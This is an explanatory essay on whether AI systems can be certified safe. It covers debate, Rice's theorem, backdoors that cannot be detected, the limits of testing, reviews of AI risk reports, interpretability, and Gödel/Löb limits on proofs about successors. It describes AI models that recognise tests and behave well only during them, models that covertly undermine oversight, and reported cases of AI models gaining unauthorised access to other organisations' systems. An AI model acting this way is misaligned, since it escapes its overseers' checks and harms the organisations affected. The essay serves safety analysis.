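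In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, and that alignment methods developed under safe conditions would have to keep working after a large shift to dangerous ones. On this view, a superhuman debater would find weaknesses in the judge that no earlier debater had used, so good results from weaker debaters would offer little reassurance. Irving's proposal relies on an equally strong opponent, which gains by exposing such tricks. In 2019 he and Amanda Askell argued for testing debate with people in every role, long before AI could debate well, to learn where human judgement fails.

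Persuasive falsehoods are clearly dangerous when nobody answers them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI changed people's minds substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people trusted it more when it had argued for the conspiracy. But later corrections reversed the effect. This gives Irving some support, since an opposing debater supplies corrections, although in this experiment no AI was arguing back against them.

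Irving also said that current models lose accuracy after a few turns. If so, today's experiments can test only short debates, whereas in the theorems the number of turns can grow with the difficulty of the question.

Yudkowsky's worry about evidence applies more to successes than to failures. If a judge falls for long-winded critiques from a slightly stronger model, as happened at DeepMind, there is no reason to expect it to resist a much stronger one. A judge that resists today's debaters has been tested only on the tricks they can find. Trends are more informative than single results, but the trends here conflict. Judges of hidden-text debates became more accurate as debaters improved, while oversight succeeded less often in all four of Engels and colleagues' games as the overseen system grew stronger. The first trend comes from tasks where a quotation can settle the question, so it is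 less reliable than the second as a guide to problems the judge cannot follow.

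## Certifying the reasoner instead of its answers

Debate judges, proof checkers and human raters all assess one answer at a time, and sometimes that is enough. If an AI writes proofs in Lean and people use only those that the kernel accepts, it does not matter whether the AI is honest, because a bad proof only wastes computing time. Nobody has to certify the reasoner, however strong it is, as long as every answer is checked before it is used and a bad answer does no harm.

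AI agents often break both conditions, because an agent that sends a payment or runs a command has already acted by the time anyone reads the record. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic found all four cases by searching transcripts afterwards.

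Some faults also do not appear in any single answer. Suppose a system recommends one of fifty qualified applicants for each of a thousand jobs, and picks someone from one particular town whenever it can. The pattern is wrong even though each recommendation is acceptable on its own. To rule out such a pattern in advance, people have to certify the system itself.

### Rice's theorem

The main theoretical obstacle is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means which outputs the program gives for which inputs.

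The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can always determine whether another program halts. Suppose a program H could. Then a program D could take the text of any program, use H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and do the opposite. D runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no", so H's output is wrong when D is given its own text.

Now suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever pays money to a thief:

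1. Take any program M and any input *w*.
2. Write a new program Q, which runs M on *w* in isolation, ignores the result, and then pays the thief.
3. Q pays the thief if M halts on *w*, and never does if M runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether M halts. Since no program can always do that, the checker cannot exist.

The argument works for other properties too. If a program that runs forever without any output lacks the property, we replace the payment with a program that has it. Otherwise, we replace it with a program that lacks the property.

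Gumbau Mezquita notes that Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, and argues that safety is about what a system does rather than its source code. But a property of the code can guarantee a property of the behaviour. A program that contains no instruction for making payments cannot pay a thief, and a checker can confirm that the instruction is absent by reading the code. Such a checker also rejects harmless programs whose payment instruction never runs, so it does not contradict the theorem.

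### Does the theorem make advanced AI unverifiable?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI, even in principle. Their 2016 preprint gives a proof much like the one above, with a procedure that harms humans instead of the payment. The proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm anyone. They then assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any computation, and conclude that nobody can decide whether such a machine is harmful.

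That conclusion does not follow, because some questions about a program that can simulate every computation are easy, even though others are undecidable. For example, a program might run any computation it receives and print "yes" if the result is an even number and "no" if it is anything else. Anyone can confirm that it never prints "maybe" by reading its last line.

Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly. The control strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. A strategy that blocks every action not proven harmless would keep people safe, but it fails this definition because it also blocks some harmless actions.

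The preprint illustrates the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny machines that write the most symbols possible for their size before halting. No general method can identify them. In 2016 the busy beaver with five working states was still uncertain, because nobody had proved that about 40 other candidates would run forever. An online collaboration settled the question in 2024 with a computer-checked proof that used different arguments for different machines. Similarly, a short program can search for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody could prove that it would never find one until Alpöge released the Lean proof of the hypothesis in November 2026.

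Builders are in a better position than the people who worked on busy beavers, because they can choose which programs to use and discard any without a proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It is about 8,700 lines of C, a language in which one can write any program. Rice's theorem rules out a method for all C programs, but not a proof about this one. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some safe systems can't be proved safe in a given theory, but builders can avoid those systems too.

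Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to stop epidemics or climate change cannot be restricted this way. This may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and their theorem does not support it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, likewise argues that the theorem does not preclude practical work on safety.

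Builders can also restrict what an AI outputs instead of how it reasons. If an AI can publish only theorems that a correct proof checker accepts, it never publishes a false theorem, even if nobody understands the AI. This works because "valid proof" has an exact definition. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "harms no one", a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues set aside by assuming that people can state their control strategies perfectly in code.

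In a cartoon in the preprint, people accept what an AI called #4 says because they cannot build a more powerful one. But a more powerful AI could not decide every case either, because the argument with D works against any H, however fast or clever.

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy's 2016 paper, relies on a different argument: each verifier needs another to check it, so the checking never ends and nobody can be completely certain of a verdict. But the same argument applies to long multiplication, and people can still make the chance of error very small.

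### Systems that halt, and finite networks

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and proposes systems that always halt as a special case. If a system always halts, a checker can test any one input by running the system and looking at the result, but it can't test infinitely many inputs this way. For example, a program could take a number *k*, run some other computation for *k* steps, and misbehave only if that computation has halted by then. The program always halts, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves would solve the halting problem.

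A neural network with a fixed maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could test them all, but 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal about feed-forward networks, which pass information in only one direction. For these networks, checking whether such properties hold for all inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

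To see why, imagine a network that reads a completed Sudoku grid and misbehaves only if the grid correctly solves one particular puzzle. To certify that the network never misbehaves, the certifier has to show that the puzzle has no solution. The certifier's computing power does matter here, because a faster machine can handle larger networks. But the result concerns the hardest networks, and a builder may be able to train one that is easier to check.

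### Behaviour that no efficient examiner can detect

A stronger result applies when the builder is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve or reject loans. They prove that the company can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get whatever verdict they want by changing an application very slightly.

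The theorem has two versions. In the first, the bank can query the model as often as it likes but cannot look inside it. For any model, the trainer can produce a backdoored copy, and no polynomial-time examiner without the key can find even one application on which the two differ. In the second, the bank also receives the complete model and its training data, and still cannot tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. This stronger result covers only some simple networks and training methods, so it does not show that the same is possible for a large language model.

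This is a valid form of the claim that some systems cannot be certified. Under Rice's theorem, a certifier can still reject programs that are hard to judge and approve the rest. That strategy fails here because, when the bank can look inside the model, any efficient test that passes honestly trained models must pass backdoored ones almost as often, so the bank would have to reject both.

The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems in cryptography. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. If an AI found a way to solve these problems quickly, the guarantee of secrecy would disappear, which would help the examiner.

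The theorem also assumes that the trainer is malicious and controls part of the training process. In the version where the bank sees everything, the trainer needs to control only the random numbers used in training and can otherwise follow the agreed method exactly. The theorem does not show that honest training ever produces such a backdoor.

The trainer can be weaker than the examiner, though, because its advantage is knowing a secret. Both have limited computing power, and in principle a student could plant a backdoor that a government's supercomputers would miss. The theorem therefore supports distrusting an unknown trainer, but it does not support the popular claim that a weaker system cannot certify a stronger one.

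The bank may also be able to make the model safe without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three methods:

- The trainer can prove that it ran a standard training procedure, using random numbers that it did not choose alone. This does not help a bank that hired the trainer for its expertise and has no standard procedure in mind.
- The bank can train the model further. Some backdoors survive this.
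- The bank can add random noise to each application. This works only if the bank knows roughly how much a cheat would change.

In 2025 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues showed that, for some tasks, the client can provably remove a backdoor without detecting it. The simplest case is a score f(*x*) that the client knows to be a linear function of the application *x*. The client picks random numbers *r*, asks the model for f(*x* + *r*) and f(*r*), and subtracts the second from the first to get f(*x*). Each query looks random by itself, so a doctored application never reaches the model. Few tasks that people give to AI are nearly this simple.

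### How much testing can establish

Without a proof, the usual evidence about a trained model is its performance in tests. Suppose the model fails each test independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% if *p* is more than about 3/*n*. So *n* passes in a row put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

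| Clean tests | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even the last of these may not be enough. A system that is used a billion times a day and fails once in a million uses will fail 1,000 times a day on average. Showing that it fails at most once in a billion uses on average would take about three billion tests without a failure.

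The tester can be much weaker than the system, as long as the tester recognises failures. A tester who notices only half of them, at random, gets a bound of 6/*n*. If the tester always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests can bound how often it happens. After its first search for break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude may share some blind spots with the models whose transcripts it reviewed.

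The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose night driving makes up 1% of a self-driving car's tests and half of its real journeys. If the car fails only at night, its failure rate in use is 50 times its rate in the tests. A backdoor is an extreme case, because a random application almost never triggers it but someone cheating triggers it every time.

Conditions can change without the model's knowledge. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Actions that would have been harmless in the simulation reached real organisations. No test of the model alone would have ruled this out, because the harm depended on how people had set up its environment.

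An AI that can recognise tests undermines the inference more directly. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Suppose an AI recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30,000 of three million clean tests are useful, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the AI recognises every test, the tests give no bound.

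### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, finding no evidence of serious misalignment is some reason to think there is none. The report acknowledges that the models may be better at covertly undermining oversight, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

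METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were adequate. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

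The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review.

METR's earlier reviews used similar reasoning. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on limited capability. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, gave some weight to several weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is evidence against frequent failures, but it provides little evidence against rare ones or against a system that waits for a better opportunity.

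An argument from limited capability is a reasonable way to certify a weak system, because it does not require knowing the system's goals. The argument weakens with every improvement in the system, and it would not be available for one much stronger than its examiners. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

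### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally, could provide evidence that does not depend on how a model behaves in tests. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts with a clear meaning. This has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

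Part of the reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The reconstruction can only be good if the description contains a lot of the original information.

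In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Examiners could use such findings to discard tests the model recognised or design more realistic ones. However, the training does not directly reward accurate or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

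Finding a suspicious thought is also much easier than establishing that a model never has one. An examiner who reads a million descriptions and finds nothing is in the same position as one who has run a million clean tests, except that the descriptions may also be inaccurate. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this kind of translation, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

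## What a formal theory can prove about itself and about stronger theories

A program that lists the theorems of a formal theory should be much easier to certify than a neural network. Its code is short and it has no hidden goals, so if the code is correct, any false theorem must come from the axioms or rules. Certifying it means proving that the theory is sound, or at least consistent. But in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency.

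### Gödel's second theorem

A theory of numbers has no words for sentences or proofs, so Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits. "This is a proof of A" then becomes a relation between two numbers that a program can check, and "A has a proof" becomes the arithmetical statement that some number stands in this relation to A's code. For proofs in a given theory T, we write this statement as □A. The statement that T is consistent, written Con(T), is "not □(0 = 1)".

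Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a consistent theory T contains enough arithmetic and a program can recognise its axioms, then T does not prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, "enough" for the standard proofs means roughly primitive recursive arithmetic. This theory covers basic calculation and allows induction only for statements you can check number by number. Peano arithmetic and the usual axioms of set theory both contain it.

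The definition of provability also matters, because Gödel's theorem applies to the ordinary one. In 1936, Barkley Rosser introduced a variant that counts a proof of A only if no proof with a smaller code number refutes A. In a consistent theory, exactly the same sentences are provable under both definitions. Yet the theory can easily prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, because his definition ignores any proof that conflicts with an earlier one.

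### Löb's theorem

Consistency is only part of soundness. No formula in T's language can define truth for all of T's sentences, so T cannot express its own soundness in a single statement. The reflection principle of T expresses it with a separate statement for each sentence A:

□A → A

For any sentence A, the statement □A → A means that if the theory T proves A, then A is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T proves this statement only if it also proves A.

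For example, A could be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

The proof relies on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions:

- Condition 1: if T proves A, then T proves □A. Checking a proof is a calculation, and T can carry out calculations.
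- Condition 2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of "if A, then B" to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- Condition 3: T proves □A → □□A. This is condition 1 again, but now as a theorem of T.

It also relies on Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any A, the method gives a sentence B that T proves equivalent to "if T proves B, then A". Suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following lines, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* shows in a slightly different order:

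1. □A → A. This is the assumption.
2. B ↔ (□B → A). This is how we chose B.
3. □(B → (□B → A)). Line 2 includes the implication from left to right, and by condition 1 T proves that this implication is provable.
4. □B → □(□B → A). By condition 2, a proof of B would give a proof of "if □B, then A".
5. □B → (□□B → □A). This applies condition 2 again, inside the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □B → □□B. This is condition 3 for B.
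7. □B → □A. Line 6 supplies the □□B that line 5 needs, so a proof of B would give a proof of A.
8. □B → A. This combines line 7 with the assumption in line 1.
9. B. By line 2, B is equivalent to line 8, which T has just proved.
10. □B. By condition 1, T can prove that line 9 is provable.
11. A. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. Because T refutes 0 = 1, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). So if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

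A consistent theory therefore cannot prove its own reflection principle. It proves □A → A only when it already proves A, in which case the implication adds nothing.

### Theories that extend the prover

Let S be a stronger theory, made by adding axioms to T. Any contradiction that follows from T's axioms also follows from S's, and T can prove this. So if T proved that S is consistent, T would also prove its own consistency, which is impossible if T is consistent. T cannot prove the reflection principle for S either, because that principle implies that S is consistent.

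This confirms one of the popular claims for theories that contain enough arithmetic and extensions of this kind: no consistent theory can prove the soundness of a theory at least as strong as itself. The limit is stricter than Rice's theorem, which allows proofs about particular programs, because it holds for every such extension of T. This is a problem for an agent that requires a soundness proof before it hands over to a stronger successor.

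A theory's proof of its own consistency would tell nothing to someone who doubted the theory, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. People who regret Gödel's theorem sometimes imagine that such a proof would have been reassuring, but they have not lost any reassurance.

The real loss was a proof in a weak theory that a stronger one is consistent. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to show that mathematics with infinite sets is consistent by using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Such a proof would have let a sceptic rely on the strong theory. But if the strong theory contains all of that elementary reasoning, the weak theory cannot prove the strong one consistent.

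The same limit applies to proof checkers. The formal verification of Breitner's checker con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. If a checker accepts every proof that Lean's rules allow, then an unconditional proof in Lean that the checker never accepts a false theorem would also prove that Lean's logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, such a proof can exist only if Lean's logic is inconsistent.

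### Consistency on a condition

A weaker theory can still prove that if it is consistent, so is a stronger one. For example, the axiom of choice, which many mathematicians once distrusted, lets them pick one element from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for choosing. In 1938 Gödel showed how to turn any contradiction derived with the axiom into one derived without it. Adding the axiom therefore cannot make set theory inconsistent unless it already was. Even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove this, because the argument is only about turning one proof into another.

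However, such a proof does not show that the new axioms are true. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so we can add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. The stronger theory is then consistent, but it has a false axiom and proves its own inconsistency. Peano arithmetic itself can prove that if it is consistent, so is the stronger theory.

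Consistency is nevertheless enough to guarantee the truth of any theorem of the form "every number passes this mechanical test". Suppose a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and the theory could prove this by calculation, contradicting its own theorem. The conjecture must therefore be true, and the same argument works for every statement of this form. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that adding Con(T) to T is enough to prove reflection for all such statements. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one, so anyone who believes that Lean's logic is consistent can rely on a Lean proof of it without believing that all of Lean's axioms are true.

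### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker than it, because each proves some statements that the other cannot. His theory includes a kind of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers.

Suppose you have some gold and silver coins. Each day you must either spend a silver coin or exchange a gold coin for as many silver coins as you like. You will eventually run out, because you have finitely many gold coins and each exchange gives you finitely many silver ones. But nobody can say in advance how long it will take. The ordinal ω × (gold coins) + (silver coins), where ω is the first infinite ordinal, describes your position and falls every day.

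More kinds of coin give larger ordinals: ω², ω³ and so on. ω to the power ω is larger than all of these, ω to that power is larger again, and so on. ε₀ is the first ordinal above all of them, and also the smallest ordinal α for which ω to the power α equals α. Gentzen's extra assumption is in effect that no computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ can keep decreasing forever.

The proof goes like this:

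1. Gentzen assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in Peano arithmetic.
2. He gives a mechanical procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal.
3. Applying the procedure repeatedly would therefore produce a sequence of ordinals that falls forever.
4. By the extra assumption, no such sequence exists, so Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction.

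*Goodstein revisited* (2014) points out that, apart from the assumption, this argument uses only finite methods. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states that primitive recursive arithmetic, with added induction up to ε₀ for properties that a program can check, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic proves this induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself.

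Neither theory proves everything the other does. Gentzen's theory proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot do. Peano arithmetic allows induction on statements that alternate "for every number" and "there is a number" any number of times, but Gentzen's theory cannot prove all of these inductions.

The proof may reassure people who distrust induction on such complicated statements, but only if they accept that the coins run out, even with the more elaborate coins that ε₀ requires. Gentzen's method also provides another way to measure a theory's strength, by how far induction must extend to prove the theory consistent. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) describes this approach, called ordinal analysis.

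### Willard's self-verifying theories

Some consistent theories prove their own consistency, because they do not meet the conditions of Gödel's theorem. Dan Willard has published such theories since 1993 and summarises much of this work in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011). Some of his theories prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product.

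This matters because multiplication produces large numbers much faster than addition. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Roughly speaking, Gödel's argument has to code sentences as numbers so large that Willard's theories cannot prove they exist.

Willard makes a theory's consistency one of its own axioms. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic produces an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's theorem. Willard found theories that stay consistent with the axiom, and he proved this from outside them, using ordinary arithmetic. These theories are an exception to Gödel's conclusion, but the axiom itself is no reason to trust a theory, because an inconsistent theory can include one too.

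### Ruling out short contradictions

A contradiction in T would not matter in practice if its shortest proof had more symbols than there are atoms in the universe. One can therefore ask whether T has a proof of a contradiction with at most *n* symbols, rather than whether it has one of any length. If T is consistent, it can always prove that it has no such proof, by listing every string of up to *n* symbols and checking that none of them proves a contradiction. But with an alphabet of 20 symbols and *n* = 100, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings to check.

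As Pudlák explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman asked whether a theory T can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction of *n* symbols or fewer, using a proof whose length is polynomial in *n*. Pudlák showed in 1986 that many natural theories can. If the polynomial were *n*³, a proof of a million symbols would rule out every proof of a contradiction of up to 100 symbols.

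A proof with *n* symbols contains only sentences with at most *n* symbols. Although T cannot define truth for all of its sentences, it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed length. It can then prove that every line of such a proof is true and that 0 = 1 is false, so no such proof ends in 0 = 1.

These proofs do not reassure anyone who doubts T, because they use T's own axioms. A proof in a weaker theory would be more useful, but Pudlák conjectures that in important cases such proofs are too long. Let T⁺ be T with the extra axiom that T is consistent. If he is right, the shortest proof in T that T⁺ has no proof of a contradiction with up to *n* symbols grows in length faster than any polynomial in *n*. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) shows that the same lower bound would then hold for every true extension of T that proves T consistent.

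*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows, however, that Peano arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of this kind for a theory slightly stronger than itself. That theory adds an axiom called "slow consistency", which is so much weaker than ordinary consistency that it must be iterated ε₀ times to match its strength. The conjecture is therefore about large increases in strength. Proving it would require progress on some of the hardest open problems in complexity theory.

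*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic called Ulphia who accepts only a weak theory and regards only claims about proofs of limited length as meaningful. If conjectures of this kind are true, any proof she accepts rules out only contradictions in Peano arithmetic much shorter than the proof. She could read a billion-symbol proof and still wonder whether Peano arithmetic has a contradiction that takes a million symbols to derive.

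### Adding soundness again and again

Someone who believes that T is consistent can simply add Con(T) as an axiom. The new theory proves that T is consistent but not that it is consistent itself, so one can add that too. If we start from Peano arithmetic and call it T₀, this gives

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on.

If T₀ is sound, every theory in the sequence is sound and strictly stronger than the one before. Alan Turing studied such sequences in his 1938 doctoral thesis. After all the finite steps, one can combine the axioms of all the theories so far into a single theory, add the statement that this theory is consistent, and continue through the infinite ordinals.

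Turing found that this is surprisingly powerful, because every true statement of the form "every number passes this test" has a proof in some sequence soon after the finite steps. For a given statement, he described the axioms so that the computer listing them also tests one number after another. If a number ever failed, the combined theory would contain its own consistency statement and so be inconsistent. The next theory has the axiom that the combined theory is consistent, so it proves that no number fails. This method makes the result much less useful, because the description gives a legitimate sequence only if no number fails, and people who do not already know that none does have no reason to trust the theory.

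Each step can also add soundness instead of consistency. The reflection principle above is the local version, with one statement for each sentence. The uniform version has one statement for each property φ, which is that for every number *n*, if T proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*) is true.

Turing conjectured that repeating the local version would prove a wider class of truths, but Solomon Feferman refuted this. In 1962 he proved that repeating the uniform version is enough to prove every true statement of arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) notes that his proof, like Turing's, depends on unusual definitions of the axioms. Some single sequences reach every arithmetical truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains that they are far too complex for any program to follow. Feferman stressed that this limits what the result tells us about knowledge.

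Adding uniform reflection even once can make a theory much stronger. Adding it to elementary arithmetic, which is weaker than primitive recursive arithmetic, gives the full induction of Peano arithmetic. Adding uniform reflection for Peano arithmetic then gives induction up to ε₀ for all arithmetical statements, which is more than Gentzen needed for his proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

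### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

People can reasonably believe that a theory is consistent despite Gödel's theorem, which concerns only what follows from one particular set of axioms. Most mathematicians accept a simple argument that Peano arithmetic is consistent: its axioms are true of the whole numbers and its rules lead from truths only to truths, so it cannot prove the falsehood 0 = 1. The argument relies on assumptions beyond Peano arithmetic, but every proof starts from something it does not prove. The philosopher Tyler Burge, whom Horsten quotes in *On Reflection* (2021), counts the consistency of arithmetic as something we know, and adds that "no proof of it adds significantly to the ground for our belief".

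According to the implicit commitment thesis, accepting a theory commits a person to certain statements that the theory cannot prove, such as its consistency or its reflection principle. In the thesis's favor, it seems odd to accept every axiom of a theory and still suspect that one of its theorems is false.

Walter Dean objects that this would rule out some reasonable positions. On one influential account, a finitist accepts primitive recursive arithmetic because it needs no completed infinity, and accepts nothing beyond it. If accepting a theory committed her to its uniform reflection, then accepting elementary arithmetic would commit her to all of Peano arithmetic, which she rejects. Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent reason to accept it that does not oblige anyone to accept more.

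On the other side, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive uniform reflection from two principles that look much weaker. The first, invariance, is that two theories carry the same commitments if a very weak theory proves that one can efficiently convert proofs in either into proofs in the other. The second is that if a very weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms, then one is committed to "φ(*n*) for every *n*". The argument has three steps:

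1. For any particular numbers *p* and *n*, T proves "if *p* codes a proof of φ(*n*), then φ(*n*)". If *p* does code such a proof, T proves φ(*n*). If it doesn't, T can prove that by calculation.
2. Add all of these statements to T as axioms. This yields no new theorems, so by invariance the commitments stay the same.
3. By the second principle, one is committed to the general statement for all *p* and *n*, which is uniform reflection for φ.

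A finitist who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the two principles. She could reject the second because it moves from infinitely many separate cases to a claim about all of them. She could also doubt invariance. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, points out that people accept a theory under a particular description of its axioms and may have no reason to accept a different description of the same theorems. Łełyk and Nicolai partly meet this worry by requiring that even a very weak theory can prove the two descriptions equivalent.

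In *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, Nicolai and Mario Piazza defend a compromise. They argue that everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed core, which includes the claim that the theory's axioms are true. This core need not by itself prove anything new about numbers. Whether someone is also committed to reflection depends on why they accepted the theory, so the finitist can stop at the core while Feferman goes further. This explains why both positions seem reasonable, but it requires giving up the idea that accepting a theory is enough to commit someone to reflection.

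Brauer defends the thesis only for theories one is mathematically certain of, meaning that one has no mathematical reason to doubt them. In any plausible scenario where T proves A but A is false, some axiom of T is also false. So if there is no reason to doubt the axioms, there is none to doubt local reflection. Brauer replies to Dean that the finitist can recognise each principle of primitive recursive arithmetic as correct but has no description of the whole theory that she recognisably accepts, so the argument does not apply to her.

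The argument also implies that if you are certain of T, you can be certain of T plus its local reflection principle, and then of that theory plus its own local reflection principle. You therefore cannot be certain that a particular computable list of axioms yields exactly the statements you can be certain of. The argument does not cover theories that people accept with some doubt, which presumably include many of the stronger ones.

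Horsten makes a weaker claim, that people may come to know a theory is consistent without justifying that belief, but are not obliged to believe it. A mathematician who fully accepts Peano arithmetic notices that she is disposed to accept whatever it proves, then realises that a contradiction would destroy her commitment. She can become more cautious about the axioms or come to believe that they are consistent. If she keeps her full confidence, Horsten thinks she is entitled to the new belief, because she has no reason to doubt it and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. He reports that some mathematicians are more cautious about set theory, and considers that reasonable too.

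The weaker claim is more plausible, and it is enough to explain how someone can reasonably rely on a theory they have not proved consistent. But the person must already have good grounds for accepting the theory. Horsten considers someone who believes whatever a guru teaches, only because he assumes the guru is holy. If he reflects on this habit, he may conclude that the guru is reliable, but he is not entitled to that conclusion because he never had good grounds for accepting the teachings.

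## Agents that must prove their successors safe

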